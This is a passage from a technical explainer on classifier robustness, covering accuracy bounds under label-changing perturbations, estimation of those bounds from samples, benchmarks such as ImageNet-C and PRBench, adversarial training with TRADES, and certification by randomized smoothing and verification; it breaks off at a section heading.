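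The main weakness of Proposition 6 appears when f = Y, meaning the classifier is perfect. Such a classifier changes its prediction exactly when the true label changes. If ε is the exact rate of label changes, then α = 1 and δ = ε, so the proposition guarantees an accuracy of only 1 − 2ε, even though the classifier's error-region accuracy is 1. The guarantee is 80% when ε = 0.10 and 0 when ε = 0.50.

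The proposition can also rank a worse classifier above a better one. For example, a classifier might be perfect on clean images but detect faint traces of the original after a label change, and so always output the old label. This classifier has zero instability, so its guarantee is 1 − ε, which is also its true accuracy. With ε = 0.10, its guarantee is 90%, while the guarantee for a perfect classifier is 80%.

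The trouble is that δ includes changes of prediction that f ought to make. The third step of the proof subtracts each of these twice, once as a changed label and once as a changed prediction. We can repair this by counting instability only where the label is kept. Let δ_K be the probability that the prediction changes and the true label does not. If f was right on x and is wrong on x', then either the label changed, or the label stayed and the prediction changed. Therefore

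α_E ≥ α − ε − δ_K.

For the perfect classifier, δ_K is zero, so the guarantee rises from 1 − 2ε to 1 − ε. For any classifier, the repair raises the guarantee by the share of cases in which both the label and the prediction change. In the example with 1,000 images, if 6 of the 20 changed predictions are on images whose label also changed, the guarantee rises from 770 to 776 images.

The label-aware kernel of Tibo and colleagues (their Example 4), which is conditioned on an unchanged label, serves the same purpose, although they state Proposition 6 with the ordinary kernel. A perfect classifier has zero instability under the label-aware kernel. For other classifiers, the instability under this kernel is at least δ_K, because for each image the probability of the same changes is divided by the probability of keeping the label, which is at most 1. We can therefore subtract this instability in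 place of δ_K and get a valid, slightly more cautious bound.

The repaired guarantee for the perfect classifier is still ε too low, and it can't be improved using only α, ε and δ_K. This is because the classifier that always outputs the old label has the same three values, and its accuracy is 1 − ε. Telling the two classifiers apart requires knowing what f does when the label changes.

With only two classes, it is enough to know how often the label and the prediction change together. If f was right on x and both change, both must move to the only other class, so f is still right. New mistakes then occur only when exactly one of the two changes. If b is the share of cases in which both change, the bound becomes

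α_E ≥ α − (δ + ε − 2b).

For a perfect classifier, δ, ε and b are all equal, so the guarantee is 1. The same reasoning doesn't work with ten digits, because a perturbation might turn a 7 into a 1 while the prediction moves to a 4. One would have to compare the prediction f(x') with the true label Y(x') in each of these cases.

The same fix works for perturbations chosen by an adversary. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* restricts the adversary to an x' that keeps the true label, and proves that accuracy and robustness then do not conflict. For any weighting of the two, the best classifier has the highest possible clean accuracy. If the adversary may also change the label, the corresponding proof requires that almost no input has a point with a different label within the permitted radius.

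All these repairs depend on knowing where the label stays the same. Chowdhury and Urner want a classifier to keep its output constant throughout a ball around x only if the most accurate possible classifier does too. Nobody has that classifier, so we cannot calculate this measure directly from data. They suggest estimating it by giving each training example a ball with a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. Balls with different labels then never overlap. But this doesn't prove that the label is constant inside a ball, because a boundary could pass through a part of it that contains no training examples.

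Muthukumar and colleagues also use training examples of other classes, but to estimate which directions are dangerous. They rate a perturbation as more threatening the further it moves x towards an example of another class, relative to the distance that would change the label. This rating allows a large blur but rules out a smaller change towards another class. Like the balls, the rating is based on an estimate of where Y changes and depends on which examples are in the training set.

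### How the slack differs from the joint error in domain adaptation

Research on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another, has a similar bound. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a spam filter trained on one group of people's e-mail and then used by someone else. The new user gets different messages and may also disagree about what counts as spam, so the source domain (the first group) and the target domain (the new user) each have their own distribution and labelling rule.

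For two classes, and leaving out a term for sampling error, their Theorem 2 says that for every classifier in a chosen set H,

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ, as far as classifiers in H can detect. The term d/2 is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the labelling rules conflict on messages that both groups receive, no classifier can satisfy both and λ is large. In that case, Ben-David and colleagues point out, we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

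Their proof also uses the triangle inequality. It compares f with the classifier that has the smallest joint error, then compares that classifier with the true labels, which adds its joint error, λ, to the bound. If clean images are the source and noisy images the target, d/2 plays the role of δ, and λ roughly that of ε. Unlike δ, which is specific to one classifier and requires pairs of clean and noisy images, d covers every classifier in H and requires only two unpaired sets of unlabelled images.

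The slack ε and the joint error λ allow for different kinds of disagreement between labels. The slack compares the labels that a single rule, Y, gives to two inputs, x and x'. The joint error depends on whether one classifier can fit two labelling rules. The labelling rule for the noisy images depends on the scoring.

Under error-region scoring, Y labels both the clean and the noisy images. If H contains Y, then λ is zero, however often the noise changes labels. Under corrupted-instance scoring, each noisy image has the label of its original. Y then makes no errors on clean images and has an error rate of at most ε on noisy ones, so λ is at most ε. The two bounds therefore need an allowance for label changes under opposite scoring rules:

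| Allowance for label changes | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from α and δ | subtract ε | none |
| Domain adaptation bound, if H contains Y | none (λ = 0) | add λ, at most ε |

The bounds can be far apart in an extreme case. Suppose 7s and 1s are equally common, and the perturbation replaces each image with a randomly chosen clean image of the other digit. The perturbed images then have the same distribution as the clean ones, so d = 0. Under error-region scoring, a perfect classifier is also perfect on the perturbed images, and the domain adaptation bound gives exactly that accuracy. Proposition 6 gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because every label and every prediction changes. Under corrupted-instance scoring, any classifier that is right about an image in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so λ = 1 and neither bound guarantees anything. This is correct, because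 the perfect classifier has zero accuracy under that scoring.

In other cases the stability bound is much better. Suppose the noise puts visible speckles on every image but changes no labels, and the speckles don't change f's predictions. Then δ and ε are zero, and f is exactly as accurate on the speckled images as on the clean ones. But if H is large enough to contain two classifiers that agree on all clean images and disagree on all speckled ones, d/2 is 1 and the domain adaptation bound is useless.

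### When the label itself is uncertain

So far, each image has had one true label, but people may read the same image differently. If Y(x) is the most probable class, the slack depends on whether that class changes, not on how far opinion shifts. Suppose 60% of people read a smudged digit as a 7 and 40% read it as a 1, so Y(x) = 7. If the noise shifts the shares to 49% and 51%, the true label changes and the image counts in full towards the slack, although opinion has moved by only 11 percentage points. If the noise instead takes an image from 99% and 1% to 51% and 49%, the label stays the same and there is no slack, although the digit has gone from clear to almost unreadable.

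This matters because the labels in a data set come from people, not from Y. If a test set labels each image with one randomly chosen person's answer, a classifier that always outputs Y(x) matches the label on only 60% of images like the first one. We want a bound on how often f(x') matches the label a randomly chosen person would give x'.

We can replace ε with a measure of how much opinion shifts. The total variation distance between two label distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of classes. It is 0.11 for the first shift above and 0.48 for the second. If τ is its average over pairs of x and x', and α is accuracy against one person's reading of the clean image, then accuracy against one person's reading of the noisy image is at least α − δ − τ. The proof uses the same row of four classes, with people's readings in place of Y. We can pair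 the readings of x and x' so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. If everyone always agrees, τ is the rate of label changes, and the bound is the one in Proposition 6.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) gives an example where the two measures differ. Each clean image has one label with probability 1, and a perturbation moves 10% of that probability to the other classes, spread evenly. The most probable class stays the same, so the slack in Definition 5 is zero. But if people labelled the perturbed images again, about 10% of the old labels would be wrong. A classifier that always outputs the old label is 90% accurate against the new labels, which equals the bound with τ = 0.10.

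Dong and colleagues argue that some perturbations change the true label in adversarial training, which still gives the perturbed images their original labels. In one experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network overfitted noticeably when its training images had fixed adversarial perturbations of fairly large radius, but not when they had Gaussian noise, even at a much larger radius. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversarial perturbations distorted the labels and the noise did not. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how the network trained, not from anyone relabelling the images.

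Some classifiers output a probability for each class, and for these we can compare whole distributions. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, do this for the worst x' in a permitted set. Let M be the average distance between the classifier's output on x' and the label distribution of x, and S the average distance between its output on x' and the label distribution of x' itself, each at its worst x'. Let C be the average of the largest distance between the label distributions of x and x'. For any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, they prove that

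|M − C| ≤ S ≤ M + C.

M corresponds to corrupted-instance error, S to error-region error and C to the slack. A model that outputs the true label distribution everywhere has S = 0 and M = C. Pushing M below C therefore forces the model away from the true distribution. Pang and colleagues show this in a small example with two classes and one-dimensional inputs, where C is about 0.12. As they trained a model to reduce M, S also fell for roughly the first 100 steps. When M reached about 0.12, S began to rise while M kept falling.

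## How are the terms of the bound estimated under random corruption?

The bound is useful when the labelled images cannot be put through the corruption in question. A tester who can corrupt those images can score f on them directly and does not need the bound. Suppose a post office has a digit reader with an accuracy of 0.90 on a labelled test set, and wants to know how accurate it would be with a cheaper scanner. The envelopes behind the test set are gone, so they cannot be rescanned. But staff can put today's envelopes through both scanners and count how often the two predictions differ, which measures δ without labelling any envelopes. The bound also helps if the post office wants error-region accuracy and already knows how often the cheaper scanner changes the digit people read.

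The subtraction is valid only if α, δ and ε all describe the same population of inputs. Suppose the test set contains neat handwriting but today's envelopes are scrawled, so that f is right on only 80% of them even with the good scanner. With δ = 0.05, the post office would claim an accuracy of at least 0.85 when the bound for today's envelopes is 0.75. Measuring δ would not reveal the error, because it uses no labels, so staff would have to label some of today's clean scans.

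The first scan in each pair also has to be as clean as the images used to measure α. If the good scanner has become dusty, δ measures the change from dusty scans to scans from the cheap scanner, while α was measured on scans without dust.

### From counts to a guarantee

To estimate the bound with slack (Proposition 6 of Tibo and colleagues), a tester needs three counts:

1. Draw labelled clean inputs at random and count how many f classifies correctly.
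2. Draw unlabelled inputs at random, make one corrupted copy of each, and count how many predictions change.
3. Draw a random subset of these pairs, have people label both members, and count how many labels change.

The tester then takes a lower confidence limit for α and upper confidence limits for δ and ε, and subtracts the upper limits from the lower one. If each limit has at most a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 1 in 20, so the result holds with 95% confidence even if the samples overlap.

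One corrupted copy per input may seem too few, since it says little about how stable that input is. But Wang and colleagues found that one copy is often accurate enough for an average over a large data set, because the errors for individual inputs cancel out. If the tester makes m copies of each of n inputs, the variance of the estimate of δ is

(V + W/m)/n,

where V is the variance of instability between inputs and W is the average variance of a single draw for a given input. More copies reduce only the W part, while more inputs reduce both. If 5% of images change class under every draw and the rest never do, then W = 0 and extra copies add nothing. A tester who made 100 copies of each of 100 images and treated them as 10,000 independent cases could therefore be far too confident.

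Suppose the estimates are α = 0.90 from 10,000 inputs, δ = 0.05 from 10,000 pairs and ε = 0.01 from 500 relabelled pairs. Without any allowance for sampling error, the bound is 0.84. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple allowance. It states that a proportion estimated from n independent cases is too high by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²), and the same holds for too low. Setting this probability to 1/60 gives

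t = √(ln 60 / 2n),

which is 0.014 for 10,000 cases and 0.064 for 500.

| Term | Estimate | Cases | Hoeffding limit | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.90 | 10,000 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| δ | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| ε | 0.01 | 500 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| α − δ − ε | 0.84 | | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With Hoeffding limits, the guarantee falls from 0.84 to about 0.75. More than two thirds of the loss comes from the margin on ε, because people relabelled so few pairs. Reducing that margin to 0.014 would take 10,000 relabelled pairs.

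Exact binomial limits are much tighter for the same counts. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for any proportion, including 0.5, where sampling error is largest. For a proportion of 0.01, the standard error is only about a fifth as large. The exact upper limit for ε is 0.024, the rate at which a sample of 500 would contain five or fewer label changes with probability 1/60. The guarantee rises to about 0.81. If none of the 500 labels had changed, the exact limit would be 0.008 and the Hoeffding limit would be 0.064.

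However, anyone who has 500 relabelled images can also run f on them and score its predictions against the new labels. If f is right on 430 of the 500, the exact 95% lower limit on error-region accuracy is about 0.83, which is better than 0.81. With only 420 right, the limit is still about 0.81. So it makes little sense to collect new labels only to estimate ε. The three-part bound is worth using when the slack comes from another source, such as an earlier study that reports how often labels changed but whose images were not released. The tester then has to argue that the study's images and corruptions match their own.

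### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built two benchmarks in 2019. ImageNet-C measures α', and ImageNet-P measures flip rates for ten types of perturbation. For each type, ImageNet-P turns every validation image into a sequence of more than 30 slightly altered frames.

To compute the headline scores, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error rate on ImageNet-C, or its flip probability on ImageNet-P, by that of AlexNet, an older network. They do this for each type of corruption so that hard corruptions do not dominate the average. Multiplying by AlexNet's rates recovers the percentages. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has a clean error rate of 23.9%. Under Gaussian noise, its error rate on ImageNet-C is about 71%, averaged over five levels of severity, and its flip probability on ImageNet-P is about 14%.

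The flip probability and the ImageNet-C accuracy can't be used in the same calculation, because the flip probability was measured on ImageNet-P, where the noise is much weaker. Under the weak noise, ResNet-50's accuracy must be within 14.0 percentage points of its clean accuracy of 76.1%, so it is between 62% and 90%. Under the stronger noise in ImageNet-C, its accuracy falls to about 29%, which means that at least 47% of predictions changed.

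Only the noise sequences in ImageNet-P measure δ as defined here, because they compare every noisy frame with the clean image. The other sequences, such as gradual brightening, compare each frame with the previous one. ResNet-50 changes its prediction in about 3% of brightness steps. After thirty steps, its prediction could differ from the first one for between 0% and 91% of images, depending on whether predictions flip back or different images flip at each step.

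Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more stable by training it to give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies of an image. Its average flip rate on ImageNet-P improved slightly, from 58% of AlexNet's to 57%, but its errors on ImageNet-C increased. Later work such as *NoisyMix* (2022) reported clean accuracy, ImageNet-C accuracy and ImageNet-P flip rates. These results can't be used to test the bound, because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P use different perturbations.

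### Recent measurements on the same images

Testing the bound requires clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and changed predictions for the same images under the same corruption. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) report nearly all of this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They applied 49 types of corruption, most of them at three levels of severity, to 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. The nine models in their main comparison averaged 88.2% accuracy on the clean questions.

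Saxena and colleagues counted harmful flips (h) and corrections (c), but not changes from one wrong answer to another (w), so h + c is only a lower limit on δ. The bound in the last column is therefore the highest possible value of α − δ.

| Severity | h | c | δ at least | Accuracy under corruption | α − δ at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.79% | 1.05% | 2.8% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Medium | 3.37% | 1.49% | 4.9% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
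| High | 6.33% | 1.78% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 80.1% |

Accuracy stays above the bound at every level, as it must. The gap is 2c + w, which is at least 2 to 4 percentage points here. It could be much larger at high severity, because up to 10% of answers might have changed from one wrong option to another. If 10% did, α − δ would be only about 70%.

Liu's formula requires correctness and stability to be independent, and these counts also show that they were not. At low severity, corruption changed about 2% of the right answers and at least 9% of the wrong ones. At high severity, it changed about 7% of the right answers and at least 15% of the wrong ones. The models' wrong answers were two to four times as likely to change as their right ones, or more if w is large.

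In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy by correcting more predictions than it makes wrong. But they chose test images on which corruption affects the predictions, so their flip rates would overstate δ for ordinary images.

How bad a corruption looks is a poor guide to δ. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, severe darkening lowered the models' average accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Mild glass blur must therefore have changed at least 8.1% of answers, compared with an average of around 3% for mild corruptions, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another. A tester who averages δ over many corruptions has to weight each by how often it occurs in use, or the average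 won't reflect the conditions in which the classifier is used.

Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect changed labels. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.1 points, and mirroring the image from left to right lowered it by 6.9. Inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about the colour of a car, and mirroring changes the answer to one about which object is on the left. Saxena and colleagues treat both drops as failures of the models, but they scored against the original answers, so a model that described the altered image correctly would be marked wrong on such questions.

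### Average stability and probabilistic robustness

The instability δ is an average, so it can be low even when a few inputs are very unstable. The instability of a single input x, written δ(x), is the probability that f(x') ≠ f(x) when x' is drawn from Q(·|x). Probabilistic robustness is the share of inputs for which δ(x) is below some threshold κ. For example, a hospital might want to know the share of patients whose diagnosis has less than a 5% chance of changing under random scanner noise.

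The framework of Tibo and colleagues covers both measures by applying an increasing function H to each input's stability before averaging. If H leaves stability unchanged, the result is average stability. If H is 1 for a stability of exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of inputs whose prediction practically never changes. Probabilistic robustness uses an H that jumps from 0 to 1 at a stability of 1 − κ.

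Markov's inequality connects the two measures. If a share s of inputs have an instability of κ or more, they alone contribute at least sκ to the average, so

s ≤ δ/κ.

With δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, at most 20% of inputs can have an instability of 0.05 or more. The fraction is exactly 20% if one input in five has an instability of 0.05 and the rest have an instability of 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, built the PRBench benchmark to test which training methods improve stability under random noise. It covers 222 trained models, 13 training methods, ten network designs and seven image data sets. For each test image, they drew 100 random perturbations within a given radius, the largest permitted change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They report the average probability that the prediction stays correct and the share of images for which this probability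 reaches a threshold.

Both measures leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong answer is not a meaningful kind of robustness. The averages of these measures are therefore not values of 1 − δ, which counts all inputs.

PRBench's results for a ResNet-18 network, trained normally on CIFAR-10, show that Markov's inequality can give a bound far above the measured share of unstable images. At a radius of 0.03, the average instability of correctly classified images was 2.36%. By Markov's inequality, up to 47% of them could have had an instability above 0.05, but only 6.5% did. Most images were very stable and a few were very unstable. The shares that PRBench reports at its three thresholds imply that the least stable 5% of images accounted for at least 47% of the total instability.

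Estimating such shares takes more draws per image than estimating an average over many images, for which one draw per image is enough. Even 100 draws can't reliably show whether a single image's instability is above 0.01. An image with a true instability of 0.02 has about a 40% chance of changing class at most once in 100 draws, which would put its estimated instability at 0.01 or less.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations that an attack program selects to make it fail, improves stability under random noise "for free". They also suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. Their figures support these claims less clearly once one includes clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by the average probability of staying correct gives the share of cases in which the network is right both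 with and without noise. This share is a lower bound on corrupted-instance accuracy because it leaves out only the cases that the network gets wrong without noise but right with it.

| Training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Stays correct, radius 0.03 | Right both times, radius 0.03 | Stays correct, radius 0.12 | Right both times, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
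| With random uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| With random Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 99.6% | 87.2% | 94.7% | 82.9% |

PGD is a common attack that searches step by step for a perturbation that increases the network's error. KL-PGD instead searches for the perturbation that moves the output probabilities furthest from those for the clean image. The networks trained against these attacks are more stable than the others at either radius. But at a radius of 0.03, they classify both the clean and the perturbed image correctly less often than even the standard network, because they misclassify more clean images. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network only matches the one trained with Gaussian noise on this measure, while the KL-PGD-trained network does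 better than both.

The advantage of adversarial training disappears for the largest network in PRBench, a pre-trained vision transformer called ViT-Large. At a radius of 0.12, the network is right both times in 86.7% of cases with standard training, 85.6% with the best of the five adversarial methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on it, and 89.1% when trained with random uniform noise.

These figures apply only to random noise. The standard ResNet-18 network stayed correct under 97.6% of random perturbations at a radius of 0.03, but its accuracy was zero against Auto-Attack, a suite of programs that search for perturbations causing misclassification.

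## What changes when an adversary chooses the perturbation?

Random noise makes a digit classifier misread some copies of a 7 but not others. An adversary can try many copies and submit one that is misread, so it matters only whether one exists within the permitted radius r. The worst-case instability δ_r is the share of inputs x for which some x' in the ball B_r(x) has f(x') ≠ f(x).

If a kernel Q never leaves the ball, its average instability δ is at most δ_r, because an input counts in full towards δ_r even if only one noisy copy in a billion changes class. δ can be much smaller than δ_r. Random noise with a radius of 0.03 rarely changed the correct answers of PRBench's standard ResNet-18, but Auto-Attack found perturbations that changed all of them, so δ_r is at least the network's clean accuracy of 94.9%.

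In theory, enough random draws would include these perturbations too. Tibo and colleagues note that, under mild conditions on f, if uniform noise leaves a prediction unchanged with probability exactly 1, the prediction is the same throughout the ball. This holds, for example, if f picks the class with the highest of several continuous scores, because any point that fools f is then surrounded by a small region of points that also fool it. But this region can be so small that no practical number of random draws would hit it.

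### Correct and stable throughout the ball

The ball contains x itself. So f is correct at every point of the ball exactly when it is correct on x and its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. Robust accuracy, written α_r, is therefore the share of inputs on which f is both correct and stable. It can't exceed the share of correct inputs or the share of stable ones, and it falls short of α by at most δ_r:

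α − δ_r ≤ α_r ≤ min(α, 1 − δ_r).

Suppose f classifies 900 of 1,000 digits correctly, and an adversary could change its prediction on 300 of the 1,000. If f classifies all 300 correctly before the perturbation, robust accuracy is 0.60. If the 300 include all 100 of its mistakes, f loses only 200 correct answers and robust accuracy is 0.70.

Random noise can raise accuracy by correcting mistakes, but an adversary can leave misclassified images unchanged, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. Its possible range is half as wide as the range for random noise with the same α and δ. Robust accuracy α_r equals α − δ_r plus the share of inputs that are both misclassified and unstable. If 30 of the 300 unstable images were already misclassified, α_r is 0.63.

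Testers usually report how often an attack succeeds on images that f had classified correctly. If the attack is optimal, meaning that it finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists, and its success rate is s, then

α_r = α(1 − s).

In the example, an optimal attack succeeds on 270 of the 900 correctly classified images, so s = 0.30 and α_r = 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. The success rate must exclude images that were misclassified before the attack. If a tester counts those 100 images as successes, the rate becomes 0.37, and multiplying 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 by 0.90 counts the same mistakes twice.

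Robust accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under random corruptions. If a corruption stays within the ball, corrupted-instance accuracy is at least α_r whatever the corruption's distribution, so the tester doesn't need to know which kinds of noise will occur in use.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary with less control, who picks a noise distribution for each input but not the exact noise. Suppose the adversary can choose blur or fog for each image, and blur always changes the prediction on 5% of images and fog on a different 5%. The average instability is 5% under either corruption alone but 10% under this adversary, so the lower bound on accuracy is α − 0.10.

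### Natural error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, 1 − α_r, into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that f misclassifies without perturbation. The boundary error is the share that f classifies correctly but that lie within r of its decision boundary. In the example, the robust error of 0.37 consists of a natural error of 0.10 and a boundary error of 0.27. The boundary error is smaller than δ_r (0.30) because it leaves out the 30 unstable images that f already misclassifies without perturbation.

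They used this split to design a training method called TRADES. A training program can't minimise the two errors directly, since a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust them. TRADES replaces each error count with a smoother loss. For two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the network output a score s(x) whose sign is its prediction. TRADES minimises the average over x of

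φ(s(x)·y) + max φ(s(x)·s(x')/λ),

where the maximum is over all x' in B_r(x). The function φ is never negative, and is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative. An example is φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a). The first term is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, and the second is at least 1 whenever some x' in the ball gets a different prediction. A smaller λ puts more weight on stability.

The second term of the TRADES loss compares two predictions without using the label, so it also penalises instability on images that the network misclassifies. It therefore corresponds to δ_r rather than to the boundary error. The whole loss is at least (1 − α) + δ_r, which is at least the robust error. Training with TRADES therefore raises a smooth version of the lower bound α − δ_r on robust accuracy.

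With more than two classes, TRADES uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities. To find a bad x' for each CIFAR-10 training image, the program starts from a copy with very slight noise added and takes ten small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that moves the output further from the output for the clean image. After each step, it limits each pixel's total change from the original to 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

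On CIFAR-10, a large network trained in this way reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step attack with a radius of 0.031. A network trained with an earlier adversarial method scored 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same attack. These were leading results in 2019, and networks have since become much more robust.

### Attacks give upper limits and proofs give lower limits

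The result for TRADES also depended on the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues tried several programs on the same network with the same radius:

| Attack | Accuracy of the TRADES network |
|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58% |
| C&W | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |

The network's true robust accuracy is the same in every row and cannot be higher than the lowest figure. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports robust accuracy as low as 53.08% for a TRADES network with the same design and clean accuracy. If the two networks are the same, an adversary can fool the network on at least 37% of the images it classifies correctly, whereas the 20-step attack fooled it on 33%.

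A proof works in the other direction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that f is correct throughout the ball, and a failure to find a proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. For the same classifier, test images, distance and radius, therefore,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a given attack.

Suppose a verification program proves 400 of the 1,000 digits safe, and an attack leaves 630 correctly classified. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 0.40 and 0.63. The 230 images that survived the attack but weren't proved safe may be safe but hard to verify, or they may be vulnerable to perturbations that the attack didn't find.

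Running several attacks lowers the upper limit, because an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack fools the network on 220 of the 900 correctly classified images, another fools it on 200, and 150 images are in both groups, then together they fool it on 270. AutoAttack, the suite used in PRBench, combines attacks in this way. It uses two versions of PGD and two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack, all with fixed settings (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). This prevents testers from weakening the attacks by accident, but it also means that AutoAttack doesn't adapt to an unusual defence.

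### Randomized smoothing

Proving that a large network is stable throughout a ball is difficult. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this difficulty by building a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel in many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and outputs the class f is most likely to return.

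Nobody can compute the exact probabilities of f's answers, so their certification procedure estimates them from votes:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class, say 7.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for 7.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability that f outputs 7, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is greater than 1/2, return the class 7 and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

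Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The radius R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second step uses fresh copies because the first 100 votes determined which class to test, so reusing them would bias the count towards that class.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 90,000 of the 100,000 votes are for 7. The lower confidence limit is about 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so R is 0.25 × 1.265 = 0.316. With 99.9% confidence, g outputs 7 for every image within 0.316 of x. If the procedure had used 100 copies in the second step and 90 of the votes had been for 7, the limit would be about 0.775 and the radius only 0.189.

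To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are two classes and an adversary shifts x by a distance d. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Some of the copies that f classified as 7 may now fall on the other side of its boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers with the same vote share on x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the original cloud is on the 7 side, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, the share on the 7 side is

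Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which is greater than one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The flat boundary also shows why a larger radius would be unjustified. For any longer shift, some classifier has the same vote share on x but makes g change its prediction.

With more classes, the full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the top class and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other class. The procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which is simple but cautious because it assumes all the remaining votes go to one other class. If p_A were 0.90 and no other class had more than 0.05, the full formula would give a radius of 0.366 instead of 0.320.

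Smoothing thus turns stability under random noise into a guarantee against an adversary, but the guarantee is for g, not f. Certification also requires many more noisy copies than estimating average instability does. In 2019, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card, so the full test set of 10,000 images would have taken about 42 hours.

The votes show only that g is stable. If f classifies most noisy copies of a barred 7 as a 1, the procedure certifies the 1, and g is wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the certified class matches its label. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so certifying 10,000 test images could produce about ten false certificates on average.

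The number of votes limits the radius even for a perfectly stable classifier. If all 100,000 votes agree, p is about 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, their best classifier had 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy. For scale, a radius of 1.0 lets an adversary change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each.

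### Exact and relaxed verification

Other methods analyse the network itself, with no voting. Exact verification determines whether any x' in the ball changes the prediction. It translates the network's arithmetic and the permitted changes into constraints, and a solver then searches for an x' that satisfies them and gets a different class. If the solver proves that none exists, the prediction is stable. The search can be very slow because many units in a network switch between two modes, and the solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations of modes. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had scaled exact methods beyond networks of about 100,000 units by 2019.

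Relaxed verification is faster because it replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to calculate. One approach works through the network layer by layer and computes a range of possible values for each unit. If no output in the larger set changes the predicted class, the prediction is guaranteed to be stable. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the outputs that change the class may not come from any real x'.

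For example, suppose a network outputs 0.5 + a − b, where a and b are both copies of the same input value, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The output is always 0.5. But a method that keeps separate ranges for a and b doesn't account for their being equal, so it computes an output range of −0.5 to 1.5. If a negative output means a different class, the method can't certify the prediction, even though the prediction never changes.

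### The best results on CIFAR-10

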